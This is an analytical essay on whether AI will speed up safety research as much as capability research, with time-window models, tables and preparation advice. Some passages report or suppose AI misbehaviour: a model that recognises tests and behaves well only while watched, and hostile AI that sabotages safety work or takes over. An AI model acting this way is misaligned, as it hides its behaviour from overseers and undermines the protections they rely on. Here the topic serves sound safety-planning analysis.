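If safety research goes three times as fast, six months produces 18 months' worth of research at human speed. That is less than a third of what people would have done in the five years available without AI. AI labor still looks like a clear gain in a comparison with the Manhattan Project, because a human crash program would do only a third as much in the same six months. Compared with a world where nothing speeds up, AI labor adds safety research only if *s* is greater than *c*.

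Even equal acceleration would leave less time for other preparations. If *c* and *s* were both 100, the window would still hold 60 months' worth of safety research, but it would last only 18 days. Nobody could pass a law or build a stockpile of protective equipment in that time.

The ratio also shows how much acceleration would be enough. Suppose people need 40 months' worth of safety research to be reasonably safe. With *D* at 60 and *c* at 10, *s* has to be at least 6.7. If people finish 10 of those 40 months' worth before crunch time begins, *s* only has to be 5.

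The amounts by which AI speeds up capability research and safety research will probably both change before the deadline. Suppose dangerous AI is 60 months away at the pace of research without AI labor. If AI at first doubles the pace of both kinds of research, the first half of that distance takes 15 months and yields 30 months' worth of safety research. If capability research then goes 20 times as fast and safety research only five times as fast, the second half takes six weeks and yields 7.5 months' worth. The whole window lasts 16.5 months, but four-fifths of the safety research comes from the first half of the distance, when people have only weaker AI systems to study.

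### How long the window might last

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden simulated the pace of capability research. Their simulations begin when AI has fully automated AI research, with 30 AI systems in place of each human researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast. Computing power stays constant, so all further progress comes from better software.

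The results depend mainly on three estimates. The first is the immediate speed-up in software progress, which they put at a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. The second is whether each improvement makes the next one come faster or more slowly, and they give a 60% chance that progress at first keeps getting faster. The third is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, which they put, partly by guesswork, at 6 to 16 factors of ten.

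| Progress, in years at the recent pace | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | About 60% | About 40% |
| 10 or more | About 20% | About 10% |

Davidson and Houlden assume that software efficiency has recently doubled every three months. The median speed-up, which is eightfold, would shorten the doubling time to about 11 days. Three years of recent progress in software and computing power combined amounts to a thousandfold gain, or ten doublings. At 11 days each, ten doublings would take a little under four months.

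If danger is five years of progress away, the chance that the window lasts a year or less is between the 20% and the 60% in the table. A *c* of 10 sustained for a year is toward the fast end of the forecast. Davidson and Houlden think progress could easily be more than three times as fast over a year, but not 30 times as fast without a fundamentally new approach to AI.

Some of Davidson and Houlden's assumptions make the window too long, and others make it too short. Companies will probably keep adding chips, which would speed up progress further. But the simulations include no pauses for people to understand what is happening, and they set the elasticity of substitution between labor and experimental compute at 1, which means a shortage of compute never caps progress. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

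The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, estimates that AI will take 1.5 years to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds an economic model around this estimate. In the model, better AI speeds up research, so AI covers the first half of the distance between these milestones in about 15 months and the second half in only three. People who recognized the danger at the halfway point would therefore have about three months left.

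#### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

The length of the window also depends on whether *c* keeps rising. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong the feedback from better AI to faster research must be for the acceleration to sustain itself without more people or computing power.

They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and multiply three quantities:

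- **Return to research.** In recent years, research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so they set this at 1.
- **Effect of efficiency on ability.** They estimate this at 6.5, which means that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index.
- **Effect of ability on research.** This is how much one more point on the index raises research productivity, and hardly anyone has measured it.

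The acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1, so the third quantity has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means a model that scores one point higher has to make research about 15% more productive.

To roughly estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave researchers no advantage at the start and made them four times as productive by the end. The fourfold figure is the staff estimate in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%.

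This is weak evidence that the acceleration can't sustain itself. The fourfold gain is probably too high, so the true figure is probably below 9%. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising.

The threshold is just as uncertain. In one of the estimates they list, algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, not three. With the same growth in research effort, the return to research would then be about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their estimate of the actual gain. But the threshold would rise if research effort has recently grown faster than they assume. It may have, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Tadepalli's simulations were also almost evenly split, with self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of them.

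Even if AI fell short of the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, it could still make capability research two or five times as fast as humans alone would. The pace would then stop rising unless companies also added people or chips. Companies are adding both, so the time left for safety research could still run out quickly.

### Will safety research speed up as much?

Nobody has measured *s* and *c* on the same scale. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled is some evidence about *c*, but there is no comparable evidence about *s*.

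There are reasons to expect *s* to be smaller. Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that capability research is easier to automate than safety research because it is easier to score. A program passes or fails its tests, and a model can't fake a high score on hard mathematics problems with known answers. Developers can also use these scores as rewards to train better automated researchers. Much of safety research has no comparable score, because properties such as honesty and not seeking power are hard to define and measure.

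The safety scores that do exist are also easier to fake. A model that recognizes a test can behave well until the test is over. Lermen cites Anthropic's findings about Claude Mythos Preview. The model's output mentioned that it might be in a test in about 1% of test transcripts, but tools that read its internal activity found signs of this awareness in 29%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signal, misbehavior rose modestly. Automated researchers working to raise a safety score might produce a model better at recognizing tests, and the higher score would look like progress.

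Lermen adds that safety researchers have to answer conceptual questions that capability researchers can mostly ignore, such as what it means for a system to be aligned and what it should do when the people it serves give conflicting instructions. Companies might use AI overseers to check the work, but they would first need overseers they could trust, and building those is one of safety research's goals.

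This is an argument rather than a measurement, and it probably makes capability research look too easy. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as running an existing model more efficiently, and less with designing new kinds of models. Progress on the easy parts can run out. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power. If AI reduces one of them to almost nothing, the total falls by about half, and further work on that process saves almost nothing more. A burst of capability progress may therefore slow down until AI can do the harder research too.

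Cotra points out that much of safety research resembles other machine-learning research, which is a reason to expect *s* and *c* to be closer together. In the 80,000 Hours interview, she also says she expects AI to do best where feedback comes quickly. If so, *s* could be close to *c* for testing a method of monitoring AI systems, but much lower for deciding how much risk is acceptable.

Anthropic's experiment with weak supervisors fits this pattern, since its agents outperformed two human researchers on a safety problem that already had a score. The result suggests that *s* can be well above 1 for such problems, but it doesn't show what *s* would be for safety research as a whole.

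Conceptual and political work can keep *s* far below *c* even if it makes up less than half of safety research. Under Amdahl's law, if AI makes three-quarters of safety research ten times as fast and the remaining quarter stays at the human pace, safety research as a whole goes about three times as fast (the third case in the first table).

#### Abilities that arrive in the wrong order

Cotra's worst case is an AI system that excels at AI research and nothing else. In the table's terms, *c* could be 10 while *s* stayed at 1, so people would get only six months' worth of safety research from a six-month window.

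A narrow acceleration might also delay the danger. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter in the wider economy, and think the narrow ones are more likely to accelerate soon. An AI system probably needs broad abilities to take over, since it would have to deceive people and act in unfamiliar situations. If those abilities improve slowly, the capability research that matters for danger also has a lower *c*. The delay would end if narrow systems then found a quick route to broad abilities, as Cotra fears.

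Different dangers can also have different deadlines. Wiblin raised the case of a specialized model that can design new viruses before any AI system understands medicine and society well enough to plan a defense. *D* would be shorter for that danger than for a general loss of control, and safety research that helped only against loss of control would come too late to matter.

Sabotage could widen the gap further. Cotra points out that AI systems with hostile goals would have reason to do bad work on any kind of protection, from defenses against disease to tools that help people think clearly, but might have no reason to hold back research that makes their successors more powerful. In that case, *s* could be close to zero even if the systems were excellent researchers.

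### Gan's model of safety knowledge

Gan models the race between capability research and safety research as a company's choice about how to divide its computing power between them and its customers. At full speed, capability research gets 50%, customers get 45% and safety research gets 5%. The company's compute doubles every six months.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces the danger of every later model. The chance of catastrophe in each short period depends on

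hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger of building a stronger one) × *e*^(−*S*)

Here, a catastrophe means that people irreversibly lose control of AI. The hazard halves each time *S* grows by about 0.69. When safety research gets its usual 5% of the company's compute, it removes 8.3% of the later hazard each month, which halves the hazard in about eight months. With all the company's compute, it would take 2.9 months.

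Gan assumes that half of what a company normally learns about safety comes from things like watching deployed models, which needs no dedicated compute, and that the other half grows with the square root of compute. Under these assumptions, twenty times the compute makes safety research only 2.7 times as fast.

Gan then asks what it would take to keep the three leading AI companies' combined hazard below about 4.9% a month. Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as that limit allows. Getting down to the limit takes 5.8 halvings, or at least 17 months with all compute devoted to safety. At full speed, the whole window lasts only 18 months, and capability research also needs compute during that time.

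In the model, the solution is for the company to delay capability work and do only safety research for the first 12 months. By then it has four times the compute, so it can follow its original capability schedule with one-eighth of its compute instead of half. It uses the rest for safety research, and the window lasts 30 months instead of 18.

| | Full speed | A year of safety research first |
|---|---|---|
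| Length of the window | 18 months | 30 months |
| Safety research, in months at the usual share | 18 | About 79 |
| Chance of catastrophe | 75% | 8% |
| Loss of service to customers over five years | None | 13% |

The middle row is calculated from Gan's formulas, with 12 months at 2.74 times the usual rate and 18 months at 2.59 times. The window is less than twice as long but contains more than four times as much safety research. This requires giving customers no service for the first 30 months.

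Under this plan, the chance of catastrophe is 8% if safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan's main estimate, the lowest level at which the plan keeps the hazard below the limit. If the main estimate is right, the chance falls to 2%. If productivity is below 57% of that estimate, no plan in the model can stay under the limit without delaying AI by more than a year.

#### Where the numbers come from

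The 75% is the AI Futures Project's judgment, not a measurement. The 2.9 months rests on another of its judgments, that outside assessors with the power to cap each company's risk could reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 40%. Gan represents that policy as a 12-month pause at the start and sets the productivity of safety research so that the result is 40%. The 2.9 months therefore depends on one group of forecasters' beliefs about safety research, which nobody has tested.

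Other estimates of the danger are much lower. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers that gave medians of 5% to 10%. In the model, starting from a lower chance doesn't change how productive safety research has to be, because Gan lowers the limit on the hazard in proportion.

Two other assumptions matter more for *s*/*c*. The first is that AI speeds up only capability research. Over the 18 months, capability research becomes 28 times as fast, while safety research at its usual share keeps the same pace. Each step in capability at the end therefore comes with one twenty-eighth as much safety research as an equal step at the start. This is an extreme version of Lermen's asymmetry, and it makes racing ahead look worse than it would if AI also sped up safety research.

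The second assumption is that lessons from weak models protect people just as well from strong ones. Without it, a year of safety research at the start is less attractive. Gan tests a case in which half the knowledge becomes useless by the end of the window and safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve. The best time to begin a 12-month pause then moves from the first day to the ninth month. But starting in the ninth month instead of on the first day only lowers the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 27%.

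### Redirecting labor and slowing capability research

Moving AI labor from capability research to safety research raises *s* and lowers *c*, so *s*/*c* rises. The first transfers slow capability research only slightly. In Cotra's example, a company with the AI equivalent of 100,000 people puts 100 of them on safety. Suppose the pace of each kind of research grows with the square root of its labor. If the company moves another 9,900 to safety, safety research goes ten times as fast, and capability research slows by only about 5%.

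However, extra AI labor may not help if the slow part of safety research is work that only people can do. The next table starts from a *D* of 60, a *c* of 10 and an *s* of 3, with 5% of AI labor on safety. In one column, all safety research speeds up with the square root of labor, while in the other, about a quarter of it stays at the human pace. The figures are again illustrative.

| Policy | Length of the window | Safety research if all of it speeds up | Safety research if a quarter can't |
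|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6 months | 18 months' worth | 18 months' worth |
| Halve the pace of capability research | 12 months | 36 | 36 |
| Put half of AI labor on safety | 8 months | 78 | 29 |
| Stop capability research for a year, with safety labor unchanged | 18 months | 54 | 54 |
| Stop it for a year, with all AI labor on safety | 18 months | 179 | 62 |

If safety research mainly lacks labor, redirecting half of the workforce to it helps more than a year's halt that leaves the freed labor idle. If human work is the main limit, the halt helps nearly twice as much as redirecting, because people need the extra time. A company that doesn't know which is true has a reason to do some of both.

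Cotra supports both pausing and redirecting AI labor from capability research to protection. She hopes people will pause at the edge of an intelligence explosion because she thinks 12 months is too short to get everything in order. She also thinks redirection could make a pause less of an all-or-nothing choice, since companies could shift the labor gradually.

Slowing down doesn't automatically make people safer, though. In Gan's model, a month of delay helps only if

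knowledge gained in the month × hazard still to come > hazard of running the current model for that month

At the start of the window, the current model is fairly safe and nearly all the danger is still to come, so a month of delay is very valuable. After about 16 months, the current model is so dangerous that a month of safety research at the usual share no longer makes up for the risk of keeping it running.

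Slowing down can do harm if safety research produces nothing. Gan tests a rule that raises safety research to 25% of compute and cuts capability research from 50% to 7.7%, which stretches the window from 18 months to 30. With useless safety research, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points, because companies spend longer running dangerous models. But a pause early enough in the window lowers the risk slightly even if safety research is useless, because companies resume with more compute and pass through the most dangerous stages faster.

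Rivals limit how far anyone can slow down. The window closes when the first developer reaches the danger, so a leader that halves its *c* doubles the window only if nobody overtakes it. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A halt of up to a year might therefore add time. After that, the time left would depend on the rival's *c*, and the rival might put even less of its labor into safety.

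## Which lessons from past programs still apply?

A lesson from a past program still applies if what delayed that program would also delay one in which AI does the research. The Manhattan Project paid some scientists more than its managers thought justified because it couldn't do without them. A company with 100,000 automated researchers wouldn't have that problem. But more researchers, human or automated, would have done little to shorten Groves's wait for magnets or Moderna's wait for trial volunteers to catch the virus.

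### When researchers were scarce

Past programs had to recruit early because good researchers were rare and newcomers took time to train. Byrnes (2023) applies this lesson to AI safety in *"Endgame safety" for AGI*, a forum post about safety work left until someone is about to build AI that could get out of control. He argues that a project can't quickly hire as many people as it wants, since it soon has to take those who know less or need long training, so he wants more people to learn about the field now.

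Automated researchers weaken this argument, because a company can run as many copies of a trained one as it has chips for. The argument still holds for the people who direct them and judge their results. If 50 people supervise 100,000 automated researchers, each person is responsible for 2,000, and training a 51st may take years. The field may therefore need fewer people to run experiments and more who can tell a good result from a bad one. It still can't skip having people run experiments, because that is mostly how researchers learn to judge them.

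Past programs also had to divide problems among specialists and neglect some approaches because they lacked staff, as Los Alamos did with implosion. A company with abundant AI labor could put a full team on every plausible approach to a safety problem, provided the approaches don't each need a large training run. The extra labor would help less where each idea builds on the one before.

Byrnes expects conceptual research to take years of calendar time, however many people join in. That may be too pessimistic for automated researchers, because three years of thinking takes about five weeks at 30 times human speed. But if people have to understand each idea before the work can continue, their pace becomes the limit again.

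### When people waited for something else

The timetables of past programs are still a fair guide when factories, tests or permission limit how fast work can go, because more research labor doesn't make a machine arrive sooner. Protective equipment against engineered diseases is the clearest case. Operation Warp Speed had plenty of money, yet by its deadline companies had released only about a fifth of the vaccine doses it wanted. A rush order for respirators would probably face similar shortages of machines, materials and trained staff.

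In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin imagines an AI system that designs an excellent protective device and tells people to make ten billion of them, but doesn't help them do it. Cotra thinks AI will generally be better at coming up with ideas than at carrying them out. People can rate a written plan immediately and train AI on the ratings, but training AI to manage thousands of workers for a year is much harder. She also thinks AI that outperforms every human expert could have robots doing much of the physical work within a year or two. That would probably be too late if the window is 12 months.

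Timetables from past programs can mislead planners when research removes a slow step. Apollo might have needed many fewer engine tests with better theory, and the Manhattan Project might have needed much less construction with a working gas centrifuge. So planners should also ask whether AI could find a way around a slow step, for example by designing a respirator that existing factories can make.

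Many safety tests can't be run until the AI systems exist, but people can agree beforehand on what to measure. Cotra wants AI companies to publish their best internal test scores every three months, including those of unreleased models, because a company could speed up its own research with a model that nobody outside it has seen. She also wants to know what share of code changes AI both wrote and reviewed, as a sign of how much authority people have handed to AI.

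She doubts that test scores alone would lead anyone to issue a warning, because AI systems keep reaching the top score and researchers then have to write harder tests. A company that noticed it was making discoveries faster would have clearer evidence, but that evidence would come late.

Permission is harder to predict from history because it depends so much on who is in charge. Groves moved within days to buy a site that his predecessor had put off buying all summer. A company could likewise give safety research more chips in a day, but Cotra thinks large companies are bad at abrupt changes. She notes that companies don't say in their safety plans what share of AI labor will go to safety, and she thinks they should raise that share steadily as AI improves.

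A law could require companies to spend half their compute on safety, but Cotra points out that officials would have to define safety research and find inspectors who understood it. If the companies agreed among themselves to do the same, they would probably face antitrust problems.

### Cotra's advice on preparation

Cotra advises starting now on work with long lead times because she expects AI systems in crunch time to think faster than people and understand the situation much better than anyone does now. Those systems could work out the details of a US–China treaty, but only if someone thought to ask them for one.

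Funders also need time to prepare for the shift from salaries to AI labor. Cotra thinks a foundation should keep testing whether AI can do its grantees' work and track its AI spending separately from its other grants. If it expects crunch time in six years, AI labor should be a large part of its spending by then.

The foundation may also need a new way to approve grants. At Open Philanthropy, a junior employee usually proposed a grant and then had to convince two to four layers of managers. Cotra doubts that anyone would trust this process with a billion-dollar purchase of AI labor. She worries most that AI will become excellent at safety research but stay poor at grantmaking, because staff who see AI fail at their own jobs might not believe that it's time to spend.

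Money may not be enough to get the best models. Cotra is betting that the leading companies will be within about a month of one another early in crunch time, and that competition will make them sell what they have. She is less confident about what happens later, because a lead can grow once AI progress speeds up further progress. If progress is ten times faster, a company one month ahead leads by what used to be ten months of progress, and it might prefer to keep its best model rather than sell it. A foundation that owned chips would still need a deal with the company to run that model on them.

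Outside safety researchers have reason to negotiate access early. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* proposes that companies give safety research privileged access to their models. The author expects most areas of capability research to become ten times faster before safety research does, but says the forecast came from about a week's thought and a very uncertain model.

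### What can wait for better AI

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an argument that nearly everything except alignment should wait, because no other preparation will matter if superintelligent AI turns out to be hostile, and if it does what people want, it can solve the remaining problems.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can wait. People who search for new drugs by hand shortly before AI transforms drug discovery will add little, because AI will soon find far more. Work on nanotechnology and methods of reshaping human preferences can mostly wait too, since both will probably arrive late, although they would still like a few people to become experts in them.

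Waiting doesn't work when a problem arrives before the AI that could solve it. For example, if a group used moderately capable AI to seize control of a country, the group would also control the more powerful AI that came later, so nobody else could use that AI to restore the old balance of power.

Some opportunities also disappear. Machine-learning researchers can pressure companies today by refusing to work for irresponsible ones, but they will lose most of that influence once AI can do their jobs. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant space agreement has stayed in force almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, so terms countries agree to now could outlast crunch time.

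Governments can make early agreements easier to accept by having them take effect only if certain conditions are met. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest limits on claiming resources in space that would apply only once an intelligence explosion had begun or the space economy had reached 1% of the size of Earth's.

The table sorts several preparations by what limits them. The last column is a judgment.

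| Preparation | Main limit | Do past timetables help? |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiles of protective equipment | Factories, materials and trained staff | Yes, especially Operation Warp Speed's |
| Compute reserved for safety | Whether company leaders will give up other uses of it | Hardly, since a company can reassign chips in a day |
| Agreed tests | Research to design them, then agreement on what the results mean | Only for the agreement |
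| Decision rules written in advance | Authority to adopt and enforce them | For laws, but less for a company's own rules |
| International agreements | Consent of governments and the public | Yes, though past treaties are a better guide than crash programs |
| Access to frontier models | Price, and whether companies will sell | No |
| People able to judge AI research | Time to learn | Yes, unless AI tutors greatly speed up learning |

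### Will later AI labor swamp today's safety research?

People can't leave alignment to an aligned superintelligence, because they have to solve alignment to get one. But they could leave much of the research to weaker automated researchers during crunch time. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a forum post from 2025, describes two ways in which human and AI work might combine:

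additive: total research = human research + AI research

multiplicative: useful research = human understanding × AI research

In the additive model, the problem takes a certain amount of research, and it doesn't matter who does it. If people do 100 researcher-years of research before crunch time and AI does 10,000 during it, the early work adds only 1% to what AI does.

In the multiplicative model, AI research is useful only to the extent that people can direct and judge it. Suppose people could use 10% of those 10,000 researcher-years without the early work and 20% with it. The 100 early researcher-years would then add 1,000 useful ones, a tenfold return. The post suggests the same return but gives no data to support it.

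The additive model assumes that AI can choose good questions and check its own answers, while the multiplicative model assumes that people will still have to do both and that what they learn from today's AI will hold for later systems. If those lessons don't hold, early research could even do harm by making people confident in wrong ideas.

Even in the additive model, later labor far exceeds early work only if safety research speeds up enormously. If research goes three times as fast during a six-month crunch time, it produces 18 months' worth of work, half of what the same people could do in the three years before. To produce ten times as much as in those three years, research would have to go 60 times as fast.

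One commenter on the post doubted that a shortage of expert supervisors would hold research back for long, and preferred to work on oversight methods, such as monitoring an AI system's reasoning or having AI systems debate each other. With better oversight, a company could use more powerful models at the same risk of catastrophe, which would help with every research problem. A reply objected that nobody can measure this risk, and that learning to measure it would take fundamental research. The commenter then suggested asking how worried the safety team is about each plan. A company could act on the answer, but a team with a mistaken theory might worry equally about a safe plan and a disastrous one.

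Early research can also be useful even if people don't finish it. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that automated researchers could start from an incomplete theory that people hand them. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI systems' judgment about what to study, which is risky if the systems might be untrustworthy. One commenter on the post guessed that a short deadline still makes such research about ten times less useful, because people could spend the same hours on existing AI systems or on policy.

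Ord, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued more broadly in 2014 for doing certain kinds of work early. He recommended that people trying to reduce existential risk focus more over the next decade on choosing a direction, improving their own abilities and helping the field grow. Automated researchers make it less important to add staff, but a wrong direction would do more damage because far more labor would follow it.

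If late research is so much more productive, people might want crunch time to come sooner. Byrnes compares this to having every safety researcher hibernate for several years and then resume work. A commenter on his post described a case where sooner might be better. If one of the three companies with the best models focuses on safety, perhaps a third of automated research will go to safety. If five more companies catch up and care little about safety, the share could fall to an eighth. Another reason, from MacAskill and Moorhouse, is that faster progress in algorithms now would leave less room for a sudden jump later. Byrnes distrusts such arguments because they depend on guessing which obstacles will appear and in what order.

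Each model can be right about a different kind of work. AI will probably be able to repeat most experiments that have a clear score, so these fit the additive model. The multiplicative model fits research that teaches people which questions to ask, or that turns a vague problem into one AI can work on. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* adds that AI can already take over many safety procedures that people have designed, even if it can't yet do the research itself. Automating these procedures now would also give people practice before crunch time.

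Researchers can account for this when deciding what to do first. Suppose someone has two projects that would each take a year, one mostly coding and the other mostly conceptual, and AI will make coding ten times faster a year from now. Starting with the coding project takes 24 months in total, while starting with the conceptual one takes a little over 13. Starting with the conceptual project would be the slower choice if AI turns out to speed up conceptual work instead.
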